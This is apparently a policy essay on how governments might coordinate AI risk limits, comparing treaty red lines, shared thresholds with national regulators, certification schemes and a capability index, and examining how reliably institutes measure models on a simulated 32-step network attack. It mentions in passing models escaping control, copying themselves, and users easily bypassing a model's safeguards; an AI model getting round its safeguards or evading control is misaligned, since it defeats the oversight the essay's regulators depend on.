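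One ban suggested by the Call's organisers, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, has already run into this problem. More than 120 countries discussed such weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but every member state had to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The delegates settled for two more years of work on proposals that might not be binding. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to talk for a 14th year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

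The Geneva talks may be an unusually hard case, because armies want autonomous weapons, whereas no government is likely to want a model that escapes its control. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. They probably gave up nothing they wanted by agreeing to this, but they would have to give up a great deal under a cap on training.

The organisers reply that determined coalitions have written binding treaties without the largest military powers, such as the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. This reply is hard to reconcile with the argument from the most permissive country. A country that clears its landmines makes its own fields safer whether or not others sign, but an AI treaty without the most permissive country would leave most of a global risk in place.

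*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, calling agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". But the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues needs only two governments to begin with. Its drafters expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all the others through their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign yet, and that signing would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead and creating powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

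Governments would also want to be able to leave the agreement. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He proposes that a new organisation set the conditions for relaxing a compute cap after a fixed period, and that states be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He also expects sovereignty to matter less to governments that take the danger seriously, as it did when states let nuclear inspectors in. An exit clause might persuade more states to join, but any country that withdrew could become the permissive one.

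### What a short list leaves to national law

Several of the proposed red lines, including the Global Call's examples of social scoring and chatbots that pose as humans, concern harms that stay mostly in one country. If country A allows undisclosed chatbots, people in A bear most of the harm, and country B can enforce its own ban without A's help. Advocates can defend such prohibitions on human rights grounds, and all 193 UNESCO members have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. But the danger of a permissive neighbour adds little to the human rights argument.

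A compute cap can also restrict models that pose little danger. A country would need an exemption from the treaty's technical body to train a medical model with more than 10^24 operations. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but the United States or China could veto any of them.

Advocates of red lines reply that a short list of prohibitions leaves everything else to national law. For example, governments could ban the release of any model able to attack hardened infrastructure on its own, and countries A and B could still choose different release conditions for weaker models. This version of the single limit is close to a common target with national limits, plus a few absolute prohibitions.

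Much then depends on who decides whether a model has crossed the line. Under the IDAIS proposals, the developer's own regulator would judge the evidence first, and it could accept a weak case from a leading company that its government wanted to protect. An audit of that country's regulations might not reveal a lenient decision about one model. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by putting American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre, which would give those two governments a veto over large training runs in every other member country.

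## The case for a common target with national limits

Supporters of a common target with national limits want each country's own regulator, rather than American and Chinese inspectors, to make decisions about individual models. Three proposals come close to this design but differ a good deal in how much freedom they leave governments.

### Shared thresholds and national regulators

The simplest proposal is *AI risk thresholds*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, addressed to the governments due to meet in Paris in February 2025. These governments would first adopt interim thresholds described in words. The warning signs would be a model's ability to copy itself, alter and improve its own code, or help someone synthesise a biological agent, and CFG would combine them with an upper threshold for training compute. Experts would later turn the descriptions into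 numerical benchmarks where possible. CFG expected the first versions to be imperfect, and pointed out that experts in radiology and food safety also set provisional limits by consensus when they have little experimental data.

Each government would then create a regulator to apply the thresholds and check that developers comply. Governments would agree on the regulators' basic tasks, but each would design its own regulator. CFG took this arrangement from nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency describes what a national regulator should be able to do, such as grant licences and carry out inspections, and each country decides how its regulator will do it.

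This freedom mostly concerns the regulator's design. CFG does not specify how far a regulator could depart from the shared thresholds. Its underlying study, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* by Behrens and Özcan, found that many of the atomic agency's standards let national authorities set specific risk thresholds and adapt them to local conditions. For AI, however, Behrens and Özcan would ideally like an international consensus on how much risk to accept. If governments reached one, the common target would largely settle the national limits too.

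CFG also suggests adequacy decisions, which the EU already uses for personal data. If country B examined country A's AI law and found it adequate, a model that A had declared low-risk could enter B without further checks. This would save time for developers and small regulators. But suppose a model completes the simulated network attack three times in ten, which A considers low-risk, while B restricts any model that succeeds at least two times in ten. The adequacy decision would then let in a model that B considers too dangerous. B could protect its limit by recognising only countries that are at least as strict, but that would bring back many of the checks that CFG hoped to remove.

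### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than developers. States would first agree on minimum standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start without waiting for the rest.

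In one version of the standards, every certified country would run a licensing system. A developer would need permission to train and deploy a model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above that level, whereas under this proposal regulators would start to examine it. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, and so would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. Before training, a developer would tell its national regulator what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside tester would evaluate the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to the model after deployment.

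The organisation would then audit each country to check whether it had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, since a government can pass a good law and then ignore it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, already assesses countries this way, using 11 practical outcomes. A government with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor its developers directly, but the government would still impose any penalties.

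Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or rely on it anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest certifying only countries that impose the trade ban. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and might fall apart if an important market left.

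Certifying countries also keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. To test a frontier model properly, an inspector may need to see algorithms and training methods that the developer's home government would not want a rival to learn. Under this scheme, only the domestic regulator would see them, so even governments that accept the same amount of risk have a reason to want national control. National control does not solve the problem entirely, because the people who write the standards also need technical knowledge. To set a compute threshold, for example, they must know how much capability developers now get from a given amount of compute. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it, much as governments give the atomic agency intelligence without revealing their sources.

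The standards would be a minimum, and groups of allied countries could adopt stricter ones. How much the standards constrain a country's deployment limit depends on what they contain. If they required a licensing system without specifying which models to refuse, country A could license a model that completes the network attack eight times in ten and keep its certificate. To prevent that, the certified countries would have to agree on the score at which a model must be refused. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

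### An index that governments must answer

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts a banking rule, the counter-cyclical capital buffer, into a form of guided discretion. Each country or bloc would have a coordinator, such as the EU's AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute, that collects reports from developers in a common format. In the United States, the system would have to begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the agencies Mehta has in mind can require these reports.

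The common indicator, a Capability Surge Index, tracks how fast the leading developers' models, taken together, have been gaining the potential to do widespread damage. Two quicker signals supplement it: models that cross danger thresholds announced in advance, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rises sharply, a coordinator must publicly explain its decision. It might restrict the models' tools and network access, slow their spread to new users, require more audits or change nothing.

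The index rests on a score for each model, which Mehta calls Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect if it misbehaved. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

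Mehta calculates a score for Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside one laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has a lasting memory and broad access to tools but cannot deploy code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70 (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the laboratory's production systems. Multiplying the training operations by the central values for autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator uses the top of both ranges and gets 6.4 × 10^25. This places Model X in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25.

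Uncertainty about reach matters more here than incomplete disclosure about tools, which Mehta gives as the reason. If the laboratory proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70 but reach might still be 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, and Model X would stay in the strictest tier.

Model X also misses two other requirements. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make it misbehave, but Mehta discounts hours by testers who lack independence or full access, which leaves 588 weighted hours of the required 1,000. The model scores 0.62 out of 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The coordinator therefore limits where the model can send data, stops it writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and allows no new users or tools. All these thresholds are illustrative.

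Countries could use the same score but set different thresholds for their tiers. If A's strictest tier began at 10^26 and B's at 5 × 10^25, only B would restrict Model X. But their coordinators would have to judge autonomy and reach in the same way, or their scores would not be comparable. Mehta proposes standard tables that should lead any trained evaluator to the same values.

A greater difficulty is that autonomy and reach are measured relative to the current leader. If a new model had twice the autonomy of today's leader, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, even though Model X would be no safer. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for tracking a whole industry. But a country that used the score as a deployment limit would probably want a fixed scale, because otherwise its limit would loosen whenever the industry advanced.

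Mehta designed the system for models that laboratories use internally and left public releases for a later phase. If Model X became the most widely deployed model in the world, its reach would rise to 1 and its central score to 2.1 × 10^26, nearly seven times as high. The coordinator could no longer rely on isolating the laboratory's network and would need release conditions, such as access for vetted customers only. If the weights were released openly, it could not reduce the model's reach afterwards. Reach covers users everywhere, so country B would still need to find out how many of its own hospitals used the model.

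### Why leave the limit to each country

A model's benefits can exceed its harms in one country but not in another. Suppose a model would bring country A $2 billion a year, mostly through its software industry, and cause $500 million in losses from cyberattacks. Country B has few software companies and many poorly protected hospitals, so the model would bring it $200 million and cause $600 million in losses. A single rule for both countries would cost A $1.5 billion a year if it restricted the model, or B $400 million a year if it permitted it. These figures are invented, and the argument holds only to the extent that each country bears its own losses.

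Governments with identical costs and benefits may also disagree, because they judge acceptable risk by different standards. Behrens and Özcan describe two such standards from nuclear power. American regulators compare the danger to people living near a power plant with the danger from other ways of producing energy. The British safety authority used everyday risks, such as traffic accidents, as its benchmark. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no measurement could show that one is correct.

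Agreement on measurement does seem to come more easily, as the joint test of Kimi K3 suggests. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), governments have come to agree that duties should grow with potential harm, but no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 to 2. They strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on average) and tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). The second result is only weak evidence for national limits, because the survey's alternative was different thresholds for different harms, not for different countries.

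This argument supports a shared measurement better than it supports a common target. Governments that disagree about values will also struggle to agree that a model becomes dangerous at five completions out of ten. But they can make the target easier to accept. In the treaty talks imagined earlier, country C held out for a limit of nine. If crossing the target only obliged a government to publish its reasons, C would give up little by accepting five. Governments may therefore be able to agree on a stricter number if it binds them less.

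Cautious countries could still be stricter than the target, as they could under a binding floor. Countries can also change national limits quickly. If attackers shut down several hospitals in B, its government could lower the limit from two to one within days, and raise it again once the hospitals had better defences. Changing an international limit would probably take long negotiations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that an international body would find it hard to keep its standards up to date because AI advances so fast. Governments would still have to revise the common test together, since a test is of little use once every new model passes it. But a government worried about its developers' competitiveness could loosen its national limit just as quickly as it could tighten it.

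A country could have most of these advantages without a common target, so supporters have to explain what a shared target adds. One answer is that developers could run one set of tests for many markets. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, argue that deliberate overlap between national rules makes trade easier and stops companies from choosing whichever regulator suits them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that harmonised safeguards could help domestic regulators and give the industry some stability. Anterola and colleagues observe that when thresholds are incomparable, a company can claim to meet much the same safety commitments as its competitors while releasing models on quite different terms. Governments could do the same, and a common target would make that easier to notice.

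### When a country chooses a lenient limit

The proposals differ most in how they would treat a country that permits much more than the others.

| Proposal | What countries share | What each decides | Consequence of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Thresholds, terminology and the regulators' basic tasks | How its regulator works | Other countries can refuse an adequacy decision |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for regulation | How to meet the standards, and whether to exceed them | Loss of certification, and of trade in AI products and possibly chips |
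| Mehta | An index, a reporting format and baseline standards | How strictly to respond to the index | Public justification, and possibly export controls |

Suppose the common target is five and country A lets the public use a model that scores eight. If country B refused A an adequacy decision, A's developers would only have to pass B's ordinary checks before selling there. The model would stay available in A, and to anyone abroad who could access it there. Ho and colleagues warn that national regulation may be ineffective even within the country that adopts it, because AI products can be used across borders and accidents can spread across them too.

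If large markets took part and customs officers could detect the AI used in a product's supply chain, losing certification would hurt A much more. But officers would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a gearbox.

Only Mehta's index leaves each country truly free to set its own limit, and Mehta recognises that uneven adoption would create regulatory havens where developers could escape the controls. Mehta's suggested remedies include international baseline standards, a public record of each country's progress, and export controls against governments that take advantage of the others' caution. Mehta thinks that agreement between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter such moves. If the baseline were binding, however, the design would become a floor with guided discretion above it.

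The duty to give reasons is weaker than the threat of losing a market, but it has some value. A government that wanted to favour a national company would have to defend its decision against a published figure. The duty could also make it harder to restrict a model for improper reasons. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use its powers to punish laboratories that had lost political favour. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how the coordinator may use developers' reports, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

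Certification and guided discretion would probably work better together than alone. For example, a country might lose its certificate if it failed to restrict a model that reached eight completions out of ten. Below eight, each country would choose its own limit, but a government that permitted a model scoring between five and eight would have to publish its reasons. The safe width of that range depends on how much of the harm would fall on other countries.

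## The case for leaving targets and limits to each country

Some governments and scholars reject the common target, even if it would only require governments to explain their decisions. American officials don't want international bodies to have power over AI. Some scholars fear that governments will lock in the wrong rules while the science is young. Countries that import most of their AI worry instead that richer states would write the target to suit themselves.

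### American opposition to international control

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that overregulation could cripple AI. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not, according to Adamson and Madhani's *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…* (2025). Britain also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* recounts that its government wanted more clarity on global governance. Vance did call for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, in a passage that the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes approvingly.

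The American position soon hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he told the Council that American legislators would regulate for Americans, and added, "You should do the same for your people" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that some "bad elements" of AI needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

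Kratsios gives his reasons most fully in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), where he argues that governance "must be local" because people's needs and interests differ. He thinks policies focused on speculative risks would protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He also fears that governments could use central control, set up in the name of safety, for tyranny. American officials also distrust some of the governments that would help write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

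Local needs are a reason to let each country set its own limits, and the two-level design already does that. If governments published a target of five completions out of ten on the simulated network attack and let each country depart from it, Congress would be as free to set limits as before. Distrust of rival governments is a more direct objection to a common target, because somebody has to choose the number. But allies could choose one among themselves, and the Action Plan supports cooperation between "likeminded nations".

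The United States also has a lead to protect. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters in September 2026 (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had charged that opposing common rules helps some major powers keep their technological superiority (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026)). The charge serves China's interests, but any common limit on capability would probably affect American developers first, because their models would be the first to reach it.

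American officials have been less keen on national freedom when other countries use it to regulate American companies. Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms, and officials have since warned the EU against further regulation. The administration also hopes to set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. If each country should legislate for its own people, country B may restrict an American model at two completions out of ten, even if the United States objects.

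### Rules written before the science is settled

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to weigh the merits of a single global institution for AI. One drawback is slow negotiation. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. Talks tend to be even harder when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, or when companies know far more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI.

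A central institution may also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one body to capture, and members may struggle to change rules that no longer fit. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a bad design could be worse than having no central institution.

If every country had agreed to test models with their safeguards on, and users then found an easy way around the safeguards, as happened with Fable 5, every country would have underestimated the danger. If one country had tested with the safeguards off, its results would have exposed the mistake.

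US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a related case for "polycentric" governance, in which many authorities at different levels try different policies and learn from one another. With AI, one country could open a model to the public while another restricted it to vetted users, and both could see what happened.

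Cihon and colleagues do not recommend leaving everything to national governments. Small countries struggle to follow talks in many places at once, while powerful ones can take an issue to whichever forum suits them. Separate agreements can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing the chemicals it banned with a potent greenhouse gas, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. A well-designed central body could therefore be better than many separate forums and agreements, and its founders could reduce the danger of lock-in through regular renegotiation or sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless members renew it.

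The case against a central institution is weaker when applied to a common target. Two governments could agree on a numerical target for 18 months without creating an institution, and a target that expires is much easier to abandon than an organisation with a headquarters and staff.

### Objections from countries that import AI

A few Indian companies and government agencies had just received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026. They were evaluating it for cybersecurity, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security firm 63SATS Cybertech, told the newspaper that the withdrawal created a dangerous "asymmetry of defence".

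In the Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, a director at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, draws a parallel with nuclear export controls. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and export controls repeatedly denied India important technologies. The states that already had nuclear technology wrote the suppliers' rules, which gives importing countries good reason to be wary of common targets for AI. Rich countries might agree on five completions as the danger point and refuse to export stronger models to any country whose regulator they considered weak. Attackers could then use a stolen copy of such a model against hospitals there, whose security staff would not be allowed to buy it.

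A target could also leave out harms that matter more in importing countries. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in September 2025 that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. A common target based on cyberattacks and pathogens would not cover dangerous medical advice given in Somali. In the same debate, Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*).

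Some of these complaints support international rules rather than national control. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much power over everyone else, and Panama's also wanted international rules. The June order supports the same conclusion, since one government imposed it alone, without a common target and without consulting the countries affected. An editorial in The Indian Express, *Anthropic blackout episode shows that frontier AI needs global governance*, concluded that no country could settle such questions by itself and that India needed to help write the international rules. Financial Express' *Access denied* concluded instead that India should build more of its own technology. The Deccan Herald article also favours this, but accepts that India cannot realistically do without foreign frontier models for the foreseeable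 future.

A UN committee vote in November 2026 suggests that many importing countries want more say over common rules, rather than no common rules. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved a Russian draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft called for wider access for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by a few companies and states, CNews reported. Brazil, Egypt and India voted for it, as did China (Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026)). Cuba argued that developing countries should help set the rules, while Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next round of UN talks. Many European countries opposed the draft, largely on procedural grounds. The draft contained no capability thresholds,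 so the vote is only indirect evidence of what importing countries would accept.

### What opponents of a common target would share

American officials accept some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov, though the administration had not decided how far to go. The US testing centre ran the Kimi K3 evaluation with its British counterpart. In September Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The US Treasury secretary also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a common rule, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

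The United States chose its partners in all of these arrangements, but it was much less willing to share the work of assessing risks through the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to approve a scientific panel of 40 experts to study AI's effects and risks. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it (Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*). The panel would have no power to restrict a model, but an American diplomat called it a serious overreach and objected to the way its members were chosen.

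If A and B already use the same tests and exchange incident reports, the two-level design would add only a shared number and perhaps a duty to explain departures from it. Though small on paper, this may be a large political step, because critics could cite the number against a government that allowed a model above it.

### What national experiments can show

Countries can learn from one another only if they count the same things. If country A records a hospital breach only when treatment stops, and country B records every stolen password, B will seem to have the worse problem regardless of its rules. B's test scores will also seem worse if it tests models with their safeguards off and A tests them with safeguards on.

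Supporters of national experiments can answer this by sharing definitions and test methods while refusing a target. *Learning from Difference* (2008), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's study of EU policymaking, describes a system that goes further, in which governments jointly set provisional goals and measures of progress, let local authorities choose their methods, compare the results, and then revise the goals. This is close to a common target with national limits. But a target might reduce the variety that makes experiments useful. If the recommended number is five, cautious officials may all choose five, and nobody will find out what happens at two or nine.

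Shared definitions do not help in comparing countries when the harm crosses borders. Suppose attackers breach 2% of country A's hospitals and 6% of country B's each year. A then opens a strong model to the public and B does not. If A's rate rises to 4% while B's stays at 6%, A's decision looks harmful. But criminals in A can also attack hospitals in B. If both rates rise by two points, to 4% and 8%, the gap stays the same, and someone comparing the countries would wrongly conclude that A's decision did no harm.

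Exported risk also weakens the argument that different rules protect against a shared mistake. Suppose any rule has a 10% chance of being disastrously lax, and ten countries each set their own independently. If the harm stays at home, on average one country's rule will fail, and the other nine countries can learn from it. If one failure harms everyone, the chance of disaster is about 65%, compared with 10% under a single binding rule. A non-binding target would reduce the 65% only if it led countries with lax rules to tighten them.

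A defender of national control can fairly question two assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that governments make mistakes independently. Governments that rely on the same poor science will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the two figures closer together. The second is that a common rule would be as good as the average national one. It may be worse, since the least willing state can weaken it in negotiations. In this example, separate rules would be safer if the common rule had more than a 65% chance of being too lax.

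American officials also argue that a country can protect itself at home. Kratsios told the Security Council that his government was testing new models with their developers, coordinating fixes for software weaknesses and using existing criminal law. These measures should help against cyberattacks, wherever they start. They would do less against a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone abroad had designed with AI. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios has not explained how sovereignty would protect America from that. A defender of national limits could reply that nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so careful limits in those two countries would protect much of the world without any common target. The rest of the world would then depend on both governments staying careful while they raced each other.

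## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to share a target

Countries that share a target need to get similar results when they test the same model, and they need some idea of how much harm a result implies. For cyberattacks, testing institutes can probably get similar results if they first agree on the test settings. Estimates of harm are much rougher, and nobody has a usable estimate for biological weapons.

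### Why governments cannot simply copy company thresholds

Companies have already published thresholds, so governments might hope to take a common target from them. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording that three leading developers were using in April 2026:

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws by itself | None; it dropped the category in February 2026 | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
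| Biological and chemical weapons (lower level) | Meaningful help for novices making known agents, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Twice the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

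The gap in the cyberattack row mattered that same month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no published commitment to check them against.

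The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons look more alike, though similar wording may still lead to different decisions. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021. A government that compared each new model with the previous year's models would find less added danger in each release, and might never restrict one even as the total danger grew.

Anthropic has also warned against reading its own text literally. In April 2026 it wrote that, taken at face value, its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, described help that "many models already" gave. It said it would probably revise the wording. If a country had copied that threshold into law, its courts might have had to apply it literally.

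### Whether laboratories in different countries get the same result

Governments could define a target by a shared test instead. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run three joint tests since 2024. Its members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, reported that their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software read the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from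 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. None of them had made a mistake, but the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the target had been 80, only the American team would have found that the model had reached it.

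The Network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In the first exercise, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. A government whose citizens mostly use another language should know this before relying on a score obtained in English.

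*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise, which covered AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not on the list of participants.

The institutes varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. The choice of test mattered most. One model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one collection of hacking exercises and about a tenth in another. Changing the agent's instructions or removing single tools had no significant effect in the main analysis, but luck had a considerable one. For about half of the tasks in the easier collection, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A country that tried each task once could therefore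 get a much lower score than one that counted any success in ten attempts.

Extra computing power made little difference to these models, which had almost stopped improving before they used a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On the 32-step attack, newer models kept improving up to 100 million tokens, performing up to 59% better than with 10 million. The token limit set for a test can therefore greatly affect the results of one generation of models even if it hardly affected those of the previous one.

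In July 2026 the Network published its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but lets them adapt the instructions to each model when they want to find the most it can do. This is sensible, but it still allows the kind of gap that appeared in the reading test. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, which a cyber target depends on, or studies of how much a model helps people, which a biological target depends on. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. The Network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

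If a test is shared, a model may score well simply because its developer trained it on the questions. The guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Governments without access to the questions would then have to trust the governments that had seen them.

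### The lowest cyber threshold

The most concrete target that Anterola and colleagues propose uses the 32-step attack. A model crosses the lowest of several levels when it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers must use the same software around the model, a budget of 100 million tokens, and a number of attempts announced in advance. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached step 16 on average but failed in all ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first to finish it.

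The threshold is meant to trigger extra safeguards, and governments or companies would still have to decide separately about release. Its great advantage is simplicity, because a change from no completions to some is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify.

The threshold is less robust than it looks. Anterola and colleagues would calculate a confidence interval and check whether its lower end is above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But the lower end of the interval they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. Kimi K3, with its single completion, would therefore cross the threshold if its testers used the required budget and software.

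A model that truly succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. If two countries each ran ten attempts, they would disagree about whether this model had crossed the threshold about 45% of the time. With 30 attempts each, they would disagree about 8% of the time.

Higher targets need even more attempts. GPT-5.5's two completions in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Suppose a new model's true success rate is 30%, which is between country A's limit of five completions in ten and country B's limit of two. Ten attempts would produce at least five completions about 15% of the time, and A would then restrict a model it meant to allow. B would fail to restrict the model about as often. With 100 attempts and limits of 50% and 20%, both countries would almost always make the decision they intended.

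The UK institute reported three completions in ten attempts for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and six in ten in a later evaluation. If the target had been five, the model would have been below it the first time and above it the second. Chance alone could explain a gap of that size. Governments could avoid some disputes over such results by pooling their attempts or agreeing in advance whose result counts.

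The fixed budget makes scores comparable, but attackers can exceed it. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, and governments would need to raise the budget as computing becomes cheaper. The simulation is also only an indirect measure of how often a model would succeed against real companies.

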